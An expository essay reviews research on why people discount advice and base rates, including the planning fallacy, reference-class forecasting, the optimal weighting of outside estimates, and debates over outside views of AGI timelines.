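People may also discount advice because they think they are better judges than their advisors. More confident people do tend to discount advice more. *Context of advice* describes experiments in which people took more advice when the photograph they were judging was blurred, and others in which making people anxious lowered their confidence and led them to take more advice. Soll and Mannes (2011) tested whether overconfidence was enough to explain the discounting by asking people to rate their own ability and their advisor's. People overrated themselves, but they gave the advice even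 less weight than their inflated ratings would have justified.

Trouche and colleagues favour a third explanation, that people are cautious because others may want to mislead them. Advisors often have their own interests, so it could make sense to discount advice by default and make exceptions for people who have earned trust or given good arguments.

People consider advisors' motives when weighing advice. Oktar (2025) reports two online experiments, with 626 and 555 participants, on financial, property and medical decisions. Participants discounted advice when a selfish advisor stood to gain from manipulating them, and discounted it less when the advisor seemed benevolent. In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan had pairs of people answer the same questions online. When the two competed, giving dishonest advice became more attractive, and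 advice had less influence. A researcher could be similarly wary of a funder who quotes a high failure rate, suspecting the funder wants a reason to cut the budget.

Caution explains less well why people discount advice from strangers who have nothing to gain, as in most of these experiments. Trouche and colleagues argue that the habit evolved in situations where advisors did have something to gain, which is plausible but hard to test. Their explanation also has to explain why, in *Context of advice*, people gave numbers they knew came from a random number generator about as much weight as estimates from human advisors with no particular expertise.

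The fourth explanation is naïve realism, the belief that one sees things as they are and that people who disagree must be biased or misinformed. Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011) argued for it after having pairs of people make estimates, discuss them and then give final answers separately. People discounted their partner's estimate even after the discussion. In a related study, Liberman and colleagues (2012) had pairs agree on a joint estimate before giving their final answers, and the discounting disappeared.

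*Context of advice* raises two objections to naïve realism as an explanation. If people believed that they simply saw the truth, they would have no reason to move towards the advice, yet on average they do. They would also have no reason to stick with the joint estimate afterwards. Naïve realism may still describe how some researchers react to a base rate, especially those who reject it outright, but the experiments don't separate it cleanly from overconfidence.

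The four explanations are compatible, and more than one could apply to the same person. None of them accounts for all the results alone.

### Why experts move less

Experts discount advice more than other people do. Some of this is justified, because someone who knows more than the advisor should move less than halfway toward the advice. But experts may go too far. In Yaniv's first experiment, the more accurate half of the students gave advice a weight of just 0.20, although their initial average error was 46 years, only slightly better than their advisors' error of about 50. Trouche and colleagues found no relation between accuracy and discounting in their data, so knowing more may not always make people discount more.

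The best-known evidence on professionals is Logg and colleagues' last main experiment. They recruited 70 people who worked in US national security, mostly government employees and contractors, and compared them with 301 members of the public from an online platform. The professionals made forecasts more often in their jobs. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and gave probabilities for three events:

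- Tesla delivering more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016
- a North American country, the EU or an EU member imposing sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016
- the United Kingdom formally starting its exit from the EU before July 2017.

Everyone then saw the same advice, labelled as coming from either people or an algorithm, and could revise their answers. For the three events, the advice was the average forecast from an online forecasting tournament.

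Members of the public gave more weight to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave it little weight whatever the label, less than the roughly 30% typical of these experiments. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice was attributed to people, but the public were more accurate when it was attributed to an algorithm. Logg and colleagues attribute this difference to the professionals' refusal to use the advice.

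The difference in weight is more convincing than the difference in accuracy, because Logg and colleagues scored only three forecasts. The advice gave Tesla a 20% chance of reaching 80,000 deliveries, and the company fell short by 3,770 cars. It gave the UK's exit notice 54%, and the notice came in March 2017. It gave cyber sanctions 12%, and they came two days before the deadline. On the Brier scale, where lower is better, the advice scored 0.04, 0.21 and 0.77. Its average of 0.34 was worse than the 0.25 someone would get by saying 50% every time. If one question had turned out differently, the professionals might have seemed right to discount the advice.

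The groups also differed in more than expertise. All but three of the professionals were men, they were seven years older on average, and their prize was a chance to win an iPad, compared with $10 for the public. But the finding is more believable because it fits an earlier study, cited by Logg and colleagues, in which experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice than law students did when estimating a verdict.

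Experts in a subject may not be experts on every question about it. Benjamin and colleagues collected forecasts from clinical investigators, who had some ability to predict which trials would produce a significant result but almost none to predict which would close on time. Giving outsiders' figures a weight of 0.2 might be about right for the first question and much too low for the second.

Having power over others can also make people less willing to take advice. *Context of advice* describes experiments by See and colleagues (2011) in which participants who were made to feel powerful took less advice, partly because they felt more confident in their own judgment. The chapter reports a similar result from Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), whose participants guessed people's weights. Those participants still relied more on the same advice when it came from an "expert" than from a "novice".

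The chapter gives no figures for the size of the power effect, and feeling powerful during an experiment is a mild version of running a research group. A group leader has more authority than a student participant but has also seen more projects run late. If the results do carry over to research groups, the person who sets a project's deadline may be the least likely to change it.

### When people's own work is at stake

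Most of this research uses trivia questions, guesses about photographs or forecasts that resolve within months. Participants' careers did not depend on their answers, and they could not influence whether those answers were right. In 111 of the 129 data sets in the 2022 analysis, people also received the advice through a computer, so they did not have to disagree with anyone face to face. A researcher who tells her manager when a project will finish has a reputation to protect and some control over the outcome. These differences could make her discount a base rate more than the typical participant did, or less if she expects to be held to her forecast.

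Minson, Liberman and Ross asked long-term dance partners to estimate how professionals would assess their performances. The partners discounted each other's estimates about as much as people do in other experiments. This suggests that caring about the work doesn't much change the weight people give to others' estimates. But a dance partner shares the performance, and people might give an outsider's estimate less weight.

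In an experiment by Ronayne and Sgroi (2018), which *Context of advice* also describes, participants could enter their own results or another participant's in a lottery for a reward. Many kept their own even when the other person's were clearly better. Ronayne and Sgroi attributed this to people not wanting to waste the work they had already done. If so, a researcher who has spent months on a plan is likely to discount a base rate more than one who drafted a plan yesterday. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would be hard to test with the usual tasks, because tasks that take more effort also tend to be more difficult, and people take more advice on difficult tasks.

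## Why researchers treat their own project as an exception

Most people base their forecasts on their plans, which take effort to make. Suppose a researcher wants to know when she can finish a study of whether a new training method makes a language model more honest. She lists the steps, such as building a dataset, getting computing time, writing the training code and running the evaluations. She imagines doing each one, estimates how long it will take and adds up the estimates. Each estimate may be sensible, but the total is right only if nothing goes wrong.

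### Adding up a plan

If a study has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of going to plan, the chance that nothing goes wrong is only about 35%, as in Kahneman and Tversky's example of ten hazards. Each step would have to be about 99% reliable for the whole study to have a 90% chance of going to plan.

The same thing happens with time. If each step takes one week when it goes to plan and four weeks when it doesn't, the plan adds up to 10 weeks, but studies like this one take 13 weeks on average. In practice, steps are rarely independent, because a shortage of computing time could hold up several at once. That means the chance of every step going to plan is higher than 35%, but delays also bunch together, and the average is still 13 weeks.

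Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) explain in *Backward planning* that people imagine the main steps of a task and skip the minor ones, and that they picture success more readily than failure. They are better at forecasting how many hours they will work than the date they will finish, because the date also depends on interruptions, other commitments and when they start. Similarly, Katt, Tawfik and colleagues (2021) found in *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room* that nine orthopaedic surgeons, over 759 operations, underestimated the total time in the operating room by 17.3% but did not underestimate their own operating time.

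Planning in more detail does not reliably correct optimistic forecasts. In the experiments that Wiese and colleagues review, breaking a task into smaller parts sometimes made forecasts more realistic and sometimes had no effect. Asking people for a detailed, concrete plan sometimes made them more optimistic.

### How students forecast their own work

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, ran five studies of how students forecast when they would finish a task. In the first, they telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it. On average, the students forecast 33.9 days but took 55.5, and fewer than a third submitted by their forecast date. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the true gap was larger.

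The researchers also asked the students when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The average answer was 48.6 days, still a week too early, and only about half of the students finished by the date they gave. As with METR's developers, though, the forecasts were good for comparing cases. Students who expected to take longer usually did, and the correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.77.

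In the second study, 104 students each named one school task and one other task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they intended to finish within a week. They expected the school tasks to take 5.8 days and reported taking 10.7. For the other tasks, they expected 5.0 days and reported 9.2. For the school tasks, they were on average 74% sure of meeting the dates they had predicted, but they met only 37% of them.

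Some of these students knew the researchers would check their accuracy, and their forecasts were just as optimistic as the other students'. So wanting to look good doesn't seem to explain the students' optimism, which makes it a less likely explanation for the NeurIPS authors' optimism too.

The third study recorded 78 students thinking aloud as they estimated when they would finish a school project. In the 67 audible recordings, an average of 71% of a student's thoughts concerned plans for the project and how the work would go, and only 3% concerned problems that might come up. Another 7% concerned past projects, nearly all of which had gone well. Only 1% concerned other people's experience, the nearest thing to an outsider's reference class. On average, the students were 84% confident that they would finish on time, and 44% of them did.

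The students then described a project they had finished late and one a friend had finished late. On seven-point scales, assistants rated the students' reasons for their own lateness as 0.9 points more temporary and 0.6 points more specific to the project than their reasons for the friend's. A researcher might similarly blame her own late paper on a cluster failure and a colleague's on poor organisation.

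A researcher whose last four projects each ran late for a different one-off reason should expect another reason to delay the fifth, even if she can't name it. She may overlook this because it seems reasonable to leave a delay out of the next forecast if its cause was a one-off.

Buehler and colleagues caution that the students chose which late project to describe, so they may have picked ones that really were unusual.

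### Making people connect the past to the present

In the fourth study, the researchers tried to get students to use their past experience. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due within one or two weeks. The computer recorded when each student finished.

A control group forecast when they would finish the tutorial. A second group first reported how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and the researchers told them to keep this in mind. A third group did the same, then worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and wrote a plausible story, based on their past, in which they finished at that time.

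In the fifth study, 123 other students acted as outside observers. Each predicted when one member of the control group would finish, and each member had three observers.

| Group | Average forecast (days) | Average time taken (days) | Average miss in either direction (days) | Finished by the forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
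| Recalled them and connected them to the tutorial | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |
| Observers forecasting for the control group | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 68% |

Recalling the past made no difference on its own. The students in that group had just said they usually finished about a day before the deadline, but they still forecast finishing several days early.

Connecting the past to the tutorial removed the optimism on average, but individual forecasts were no more accurate. Some students now gave dates that were too late, which balanced the dates that were still too early. This change would help a lab that adds up forecasts for twenty projects, because the errors cancel out, but not a researcher who needs one reliable date.

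The students' past was also a poor guide. If they had forecast finishing a day before the deadline, as they said they usually did, they would have been much too pessimistic. Their forecasts were unrelated to how late each usually finished, and only 12.5% of the third group mentioned the past when they listed their thoughts. The exercise may just have made them more cautious. Buehler and colleagues accept that imagining a slower scenario might have had the same effect without reference to the past, because no group did only that.

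### Outsiders have biases too

The observers in the fifth study saw the instructions for the tutorial, the deadline and the student's own forecast. Some also saw the thoughts the student had written down while forecasting, how close to deadlines the student usually finished, or both. When explaining their forecasts, 48% of the observers mentioned the student's past, compared with 2.4% of the students themselves. The observers were also much more likely to think of problems that might cause a delay.

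This made the observers too pessimistic. Their forecasts were 1.7 days too late on average, while the students' own were 1.3 days too early. The observers' average error was also larger, although the difference was not statistically significant. Observers who saw only the students' thoughts and plans still forecast 8.0 days, so the records of past assignments account for only a small part of the pessimism.

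A student who heard an observer's forecast would have been right to partly discount it. The best weight of advice for removing the bias was 43%, because moving that far from the students' average forecast of 5.5 days toward the observers' 8.5 would have given the correct average.

Other outsiders have been too optimistic. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 6,150 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. In these markets, 1,660 users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The final prices implied that 49.4% of these outcomes would happen, and 45.0% did. The gap was 4.4 points, compared with 0.9 points in markets about events outside anyone's own life.

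On the first day of trading, people pushed the prices of outside events down towards the rate at which such events usually happen, but they barely moved the prices of personal goals. Traders who had dealt with the person before were no better than strangers at picking the winning side. Prices were not too high for outcomes the person wouldn't want, such as falling ill, so people may have been betting on what the person hoped for.

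The two studies involved different kinds of forecast, which could explain why the biases ran in opposite directions. The 1994 observers forecast when a student would finish a short compulsory task, and all knew the deadline. Manifold's traders forecast whether someone would achieve a goal, and often knew little beyond the goal itself. A funder who reads a hopeful research proposal may be closer to the traders' situation. The usual advice to ask an outsider relies on the outsider looking up past cases, which Manifold's traders seem to have done when forecasting events but not when forecasting whether people would achieve their goals.

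### Base rates that never come to mind

When a researcher forecasts how her own project will go, she may not think of the base rate, may judge it irrelevant to the project, or may accept it and still not use it.

The recordings in the third study are the clearest evidence that base rates often don't come to mind. Seymour Fox, the curriculum expert on Kahneman's team, also forgot to use one he knew. An outsider can easily bring a base rate to mind by quoting it, but this may not be enough, since some students recalled their past and still ignored it.

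Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, asked 322 people in two studies how early or late they usually finished compared with their own predictions. They said they usually finished slightly late, but knowing this did not make their forecasts for a current project any later. In four further studies, 1,425 people followed a structured procedure to recall how long similar past projects had taken and base their forecasts on those times. Forecasts became less optimistic in three of the four.

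People can also misremember a base rate. In *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism*, Roy (2014) argues that people do use the past when they forecast, but their forecasts are too short because they remember tasks as shorter than they were, and optimism has little to do with it. Roy cites an experiment in which correcting people's memories made their forecasts both more accurate and less biased, which Buehler and colleagues' exercise had not done.

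Thomas and König (2018), in *Knowledge of Previous Tasks*, compared these explanations by having students do two tasks a week apart. In their first experiment, all 40 students formatted an essay as the second task. Those who had formatted the same essay a week earlier forecast 33 minutes and took 30, while those who had built a toy castle forecast 20 minutes and took 38.

Doing the same task before clearly helped, but in their third experiment, telling some students how long their first task had taken made no difference to the bias in their second forecast. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to change a researcher's mind with a base rate, although a person's own time on one task is a much smaller reference class than a table of past projects.

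Roy's explanation depends on people remembering tasks as shorter than they were. This may be less of a problem for research, which takes months, than for tasks that take minutes. *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days* found that programming students overestimated how long they had worked on their assignments 79% of the time, usually by 45% or more. Errors in either direction are another reason to prefer written records.

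### Base rates judged irrelevant

A researcher who knows how long past projects took may still believe that hers is different. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) asked the managers of 219 completed IT projects to rate, from one to ten, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Managers gave 59 of the projects (27%) a rating of seven or higher. The researchers then found a similar earlier project in the same organisation or industry for all 59.

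One manager at a logistics company gave the top rating to the installation of a standard software package in the Czech Republic. The company had installed the same package at nearly 1,000 other sites, but never in that country.

Each extra point that managers gave their project for uniqueness went with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. The ratings had no detectable relationship with delays, although the researchers had data on delays for only 108 projects. The managers also gave their ratings after the projects had finished, so some may have come to see a project as unique because it had gone badly. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say they cannot rule this out statistically. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, a later article on the same projects, they nevertheless call the belief the cause of the overruns, which the data cannot establish.

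Even specialists make this mistake. In 2004, a Swedish official asked Flyvbjerg, who studies cost overruns, to estimate the risk of overruns in closing down the country's nuclear power plants. Flyvbjerg refused because almost no country had done it. The official suggested using the figures for roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum, since a job that would take decades and had hardly any precedent was unlikely to be less risky than building a road. Sweden adopted the method.

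Knowing a project well may itself make it seem unique. Kelly and Simmons (2014), in *Making detailed predictions makes predictions worse*, argue that people take the inside view when a case feels unique, and that thinking about its details makes it feel that way. Kelly's dissertation on the same work limits the loss of accuracy to some kinds of prediction. If they are right, a researcher will find the reference class least convincing for the project she knows best. She also has some reason to expect her project to differ from past ones, because research is supposed to produce something new. But a new idea still has to go through ordinary steps, such as waiting for computing time and answering reviewers, and past projects are a good guide to those.

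### Base rates accepted but not used

Some people think of the base rate, have no objection to it and still forecast something else. Kelly and Simmons describe two baseball experiments in *People can take the outside view*, slides from a 2015 talk. In the first, 157 people recruited online picked the winners of 39 upcoming games. They also picked which team would win most of 101 games, a question about what usually happens. Half picked the winner of the actual game first, and half picked the usual winner first.

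The two answers should normally match. If a team would win most of 101 games, it is the better bet for any one of them, unless something about that day is unusual. But people's answers differed for about 11 of the 39 games on average. The researchers then showed them their conflicting picks and asked which set should decide their pay, at 5 cents for each picked team that won the actual game.

Most people chose to be paid on their picks for the actual game. Among those with conflicting answers, 93.7% chose this if they had answered about the actual game first, and 77.6% if they had answered about the usual winner first. In the second experiment, with 232 people and 15 games, the shares were 72.5% and 58.3%.

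In the second experiment, people who chose to be paid on their picks for the day rated their confidence that those teams would win at 5.03 on average. They were slightly more confident, at 5.10, that the usual winners would win that day.

The difference in confidence is statistically significant but tiny, and the slides do not report it separately for the games where the picks conflicted. The sums at stake were also tiny. Still, the participants had no plan to defend or reputation to protect, so people can prefer the inside view even when they have no personal stake in it.

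The order of the questions also affected accuracy. People who thought about the usual winner first were more likely to pick the team with the better record to win the actual game (78.3% versus 75.5% in the first experiment, and 89.9% versus 82.5% in the second). Asking a researcher first how long such projects usually take, and then how long hers will take, might have a similar small effect.

A researcher who has just heard a base rate is most likely to discount it by judging that it doesn't apply to her. Students made more realistic forecasts after connecting their past experience to the task, but not after only recalling it. Most of the evidence that people accept a base rate and then ignore it comes from baseball. The curriculum team fits that pattern, since they did not dispute Fox's figures and carried on anyway. But Kahneman also recalled that the forecast "seemed unreal", so they may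 never have accepted it.

Researchers who submitted to NeurIPS read the acceptance rate in the survey question, so they can't have overlooked it. The survey doesn't show whether they thought the rate didn't apply to their papers or agreed that it did and forecast 70% anyway. A lab could find out by asking a researcher whether a base rate applies to her project before asking for her forecast. If she says no, she should be able to say how her project differs. If she says yes but still forecasts from her plan, a longer list of past projects is unlikely to change her forecast.

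## When a researcher is right to give an outsider little weight

A researcher who says a base rate doesn't apply to her project may be right. Even if it does apply, she may know enough about the project to justify giving it little weight. The right weight depends on how far off her own forecasts and the base rate usually are.

### The best weight

Suppose a researcher expects her project to take r months, the base rate is b months, and the project ends up taking t months. She gives the base rate a weight of w, so her final forecast is (1 − w)r + wb. Its error is a weighted average of the two separate errors:

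final error = (1 − w)(r − t) + w(b − t)

She can't know the errors in advance, but records of past forecasts can show how large they tend to be. Let R be the average of her squared errors, B the average of the base rate's squared errors, and C the average of the two errors multiplied together. C is positive if the two forecasts tend to miss in the same direction. Squaring the final error and taking the average gives

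expected squared error = (1 − w)²R + w²B + 2w(1 − w)C

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve, and the best weight is at the bottom, where the slope is zero. The slope is −2(1 − w)R + 2wB + 2(1 − 2w)C. Setting it to zero and solving for w gives

best weight = (R − C) / (R + B − 2C)

If the two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight for each is one half.

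Suppose the researcher's forecasts and the base rate are both right on average. Her errors have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 4 months, and the base rate's errors have one of 8 months. The average squared errors are 16 and 64, so she should give the base rate a weight of 16/(16 + 64), or 0.2. If she expects to take 6 months and the base rate is 18, she should forecast 8.4. This would reduce her typical error only from 4 months to about 3.6, so she would lose little accuracy by ignoring the base rate.

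Most researchers are too optimistic, though. If this one's forecasts are 6 months too short on average, her average squared error is 4² + 6² = 52. The base rate's error is still 64, so it should get a weight of 52/116, or about 0.45, and she should forecast 11.4 months.

She can do better still if she knows how optimistic she usually is. Adding 6 months to her own forecast makes it 12 months, and giving the base rate a weight of 0.2 then raises it to 13.2. Her average squared error would be 12.8, compared with 28.7 if she gave the base rate a weight of 0.45 without first correcting her forecast.

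| Situation | R | B | C | Best weight for the base rate | Final forecast (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both forecasts right on average, errors independent | 16 | 64 | 0 | 0.20 | 8.4 |
| Researcher 6 months too optimistic | 52 | 64 | 0 | 0.45 | 11.4 |
| Both right on average, errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 16 | 64 | 16 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Base rate 6 months too long | 16 | 100 | 0 | 0.14 | 7.7 |

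The third row shows that a base rate can deserve no weight even when it is right on average. This happens when the researcher has already built it into her own forecast, so it adds no new information. The two forecasts' errors can also be correlated because an unforeseen event, such as a long cluster failure, makes both forecasts too short.

A longer list of past projects may make a base rate only slightly more accurate for the next one. If projects in the class vary around their average with a standard deviation of 8 months, the average will miss a typical project by about 8 months, even if it comes from 200 cases. With only four cases, the average itself is also uncertain, which raises B, the base rate's error variance, from 64 to 80 and lowers the best weight on the base rate from 0.20 to 0.17.

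To use the formula, a researcher needs a record of her own forecasts, and few people keep one. Without that record, she should be wary of assuming that her errors are small, especially about dates. The clinical investigators who forecast their own trials could barely predict which would close on time.

### One project, many reference classes

The size of B depends on which past cases the outsider chose. Every project belongs to many reference classes with different base rates, and the statistics alone don't show which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It clearly affects accounts that define probability as frequency, but Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it also affects versions of the other main accounts, including some that treat probability as a personal degree of belief.

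Suppose a researcher wants to know whether her new training method will make a language model more honest than the standard method does. An outsider could look at several sets of past cases (these figures are invented):

| Reference class | Cases | Successes | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own group's past projects | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| All the training methods her lab has tried | 120 | 18 | 15% |
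| Published papers proposing a new training method | 300 | 285 | 95% |

She can ignore the published papers, because people rarely publish methods that failed. Choosing between the other two classes is harder. Her own group's projects are the most similar, but a group with a 30% success rate would still succeed in at least four of eight projects about one time in five. The lab's 120 methods give a steadier figure, but many of them may have been quick attempts that nobody expected to work.

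One way to choose a reference class is to work out what each one would have led an outsider to forecast at the time for each of the lab's finished projects. The class whose forecasts have the lowest Brier score is the best guide. The researcher and the outsider should agree on this procedure before they see the base rates. Otherwise she will be tempted to pick the class that gives 50%, and an outsider who doubts the project will be tempted to pick the one that gives 15%.

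Economic forecasters faced the same problem early in the Covid pandemic. Beck notes in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* that annual inflation had been above 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years, but in none of the last 30. The base rate was therefore about 20% or zero, depending on the period. Either figure would have been a poor guide to the surge that followed, since few of those years included anything like a pandemic. Beck, a professional forecaster, admits sticking too closely to base rates at the time.

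Beck recommends abandoning the base rate only when the underlying conditions have changed dramatically, and keeping it when in doubt. This is sensible advice, but a researcher who wants to believe in her project can usually find something that has changed.

### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in every study. But Meehl also described a situation in which the expert should do better. A formula might predict from someone's habits that he will go to the cinema this week. If he has just broken his leg, he probably won't, but the formula can't account for such a rare event. A case where a rare fact like this justifies setting the statistical forecast aside is called a broken-leg case.

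According to CogSci Summaries, a website of notes on research papers, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded in 1989 that a clinician can beat the formula by spotting a rare fact, such as a broken leg. But they also concluded that clinicians who are free to override the formula find "too many 'exceptions'", and would be more accurate overall if they always followed it.

A good formula is hard to improve on. Suppose it gives yes-or-no answers and is right 80% of the time. Overriding it improves accuracy only if the expert's reason raises the chance that the formula is wrong from 20% to more than 50%. A broken leg is strong enough to do that, but an enthusiastic team or a promising pilot study probably isn't. A researcher who forecasts in probabilities can use a weaker reason to adjust the base rate by a few points, but not to replace it.

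A researcher can test her reason for departing from the base rate by asking whether people on past projects would have given the same reason, and whether the projects it applied to succeeded more often. Suppose her lab has records of 40 studies, of which 16 (40%) finished on time. She expects hers to do better because her team is experienced. But 30 of the past teams were also experienced, and only 12 of those (40%) finished on time, so her team's experience gives her no grounds for departing from the base rate.

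Suppose instead her reason is a dataset she already has. In the records, eight past studies started with a finished dataset and six of them were on time, compared with 10 of the other 32. Her reason does predict success, so she should forecast something closer to 75% than 40%. She has found a better reference class, and an outsider with the same records should agree with her.

The manager who called a standard software installation in the Czech Republic unique would have failed this test, because the company must have had a first installation in every other country where it used the software.

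Sometimes a researcher's reason is new, so nobody on a past project could have given it. For example, she might say that AI agents will now write most of her code. Past records can't show whether that predicts success, so she has to ask what delayed those projects and whether agents would prevent the same delays. If most studies ran late because people were waiting for computing time, faster coding won't help much. If coding took up most of the schedule, the old completion times are too long and the base rate deserves less weight, as in the last row of the first table. People can still be wrong about new reasons, as the developers in METR's study were about AI tools in early 2025.

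### Yudkowsky against outside views of AI

When the forecast is about AI as a whole, people disagree over whether there are any similar past cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2005), who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, said in the mailing list post *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that "There *is* no outside view of when AI will arrive". By AI he meant a machine with general intelligence.

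Yudkowsky argued that an outside view needs cases that are almost interchangeable. He took it to mean looking up what happened the last dozen times people tried much the same thing. Kahneman's curriculum team had such cases, since anyone looking for comparisons would have thought of other curriculum teams. Someone forecasting AI has to invent a reference class, probably with an answer already in mind, and then decide which cases belong in it.

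The economist Robin Hanson suggested that forecasters facing an event that seems to have no precedent could look at past predictions of events that the predictors called unlike anything before, and count how many of those events happened and how soon. Yudkowsky objected that someone who proposes this reference class already has a good idea of what it will show. He asked why the forecaster shouldn't use all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N.

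Hanson (2005) replied the same day, saying that any set of cases allows some analysis. He argued that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on it, just as simple formulas often beat experts. He also quoted Kahneman and Lovallo's warning that people tend to treat important decisions as unique even when they could look up similar ones.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). By then people were using several reference classes to forecast what would happen if AI began improving itself. One writer on the LessWrong forum put the idea in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, and claimed that none had ever come true. Hanson grouped it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which had sped up growth. He extrapolated that the economy, which now doubles about every 15 years,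 would double every one or two weeks.

Yudkowsky wrote that he could just as well compare self-improving AI to the origin of life and conclude that it would change everything. He called this trading of rival comparisons "reference class tennis". Whatever happened, someone could say afterwards that their class had obviously been the right one. He preferred to reason about causes and settle for weak, vague predictions.

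The formula for the best weight supports part of this argument. If a forecaster chooses a reference class because it fits what she already believes, its base rate will have nearly the same errors as her own forecast. Combining the two then makes her more confident but not more accurate.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had given many other arguments and had never tried to end the discussion. He saw inside and outside views as a matter of degree, and thought people should judge a forecast by how well grounded its concepts are. They should ask, for instance, how well earlier forecasters had done when they relied on ideas such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson didn't usually try to end discussion, but said he had tried to in one post.

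A forecaster's own record is evidence about R, the size of her errors. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Yudkowsky made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction about technology at each stage of his career. The writer later said that a second version would either drop the post's overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. But a poor reference class doesn't make anyone's inside view accurate, and if both are bad, neither deserves much confidence.

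Yudkowsky's argument gives little support to a researcher who wants to discount a base rate for her own project. He accepted that the outside view works for students' homework, because each assignment is like another ball drawn from the same barrel. Conference submissions and the finishing dates of routine studies are much more like homework than like the arrival of self-improving AI.

### What people mean by "outside view"

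Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that the phrase originally meant forecasting from a reference class. He said people had come to use it for many other things, such as extending a trend, deferring to experts or markets, and doubting a claim because it sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The experiments that support forecasting from reference classes don't support these other methods, but calling them "the outside view" can make them seem equally well supported.

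Kokotajlo wanted people to stop saying "inside view" and "outside view" and to name the method instead. He didn't object to reference classes, or to the other methods when they suited the question. One of his examples was a forecaster who doubles an estimate because things usually take longer than people expect, but admits he should look for data. Kokotajlo called that bias correction, and it is weaker evidence than a list of past projects.

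One reviewer of the post replied that people misuse plenty of useful words and asking what someone means would be enough. He thought "taboo the outside view" had itself become a slogan that made conversations worse. Kokotajlo accepted that the milder advice was sensible but stood by his own. Another reader kept using "inside view" and "outside view" because they distinguished reasoning about mechanisms from reasoning based on patterns, without implying that either was better.

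When an outsider tells a researcher that her project will probably fail "on the outside view", she can ask which past projects the outsider has in mind. If the outsider has a list, she should check how well it fits her project and weight the base rate accordingly. If the outsider has no list, she has heard one person's opinion and can treat it like any other advice.

### Davidson's forecast from reference classes

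In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to do what Yudkowsky had said was impossible. He estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036 while deliberately leaving out everything known about how AI works or how close it was to AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

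He treated each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The field began in 1956, so 64 trials had failed by the end of 2020. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace then puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(64 + 2), and the chance of success by 2036 at about 20%. But the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years.

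Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a lower starting chance drawn from reference classes. If the starting chance is 1/N, the chance for the next year after n years of failure is 1/(N + n). With his preferred N of 300, the chance had fallen only to 1/364 by the end of 2020. The table shows what each class implies for 2036 when each calendar year counts as one trial.

| Reference class | Starting chance per year | Chance of AGI by 2036 | How informative Davidson found it |
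|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 to 1/50 | 0.5% to 12% | Most informative |
| Technologies with a transformative effect on work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% | Somewhat informative |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Below 9%, or below 4% | Weakly informative |
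| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% | Least informative |

A starting chance of 1/300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson then tried counting trials by growth in the number of researchers and in computing power, both of which were rising fast. He combined these versions, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and reached a central estimate of 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

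Davidson had the best data on mathematical conjectures, but he doubted that solving one is much like building AGI. The ambitious technologies were more relevant, but he had only 11 examples, and because all were successes, he had to guess how large a correction to make. He called all four arguments fairly weak. Hájek and Hanson were among the reviewers of the full report.

Others criticised the choice of classes and the model itself. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the forecast, stresses how much the result depends on the reference classes. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that guide wrote that it made no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, and called the method useless. Another commenter, replying to Davidson's post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, proposed using people interested in when AGI will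 arrive as the reference class. The commenter argued that if the number of these people grows exponentially until AGI arrives, most of them will live shortly before then, so anyone asking the question should expect AGI soon.

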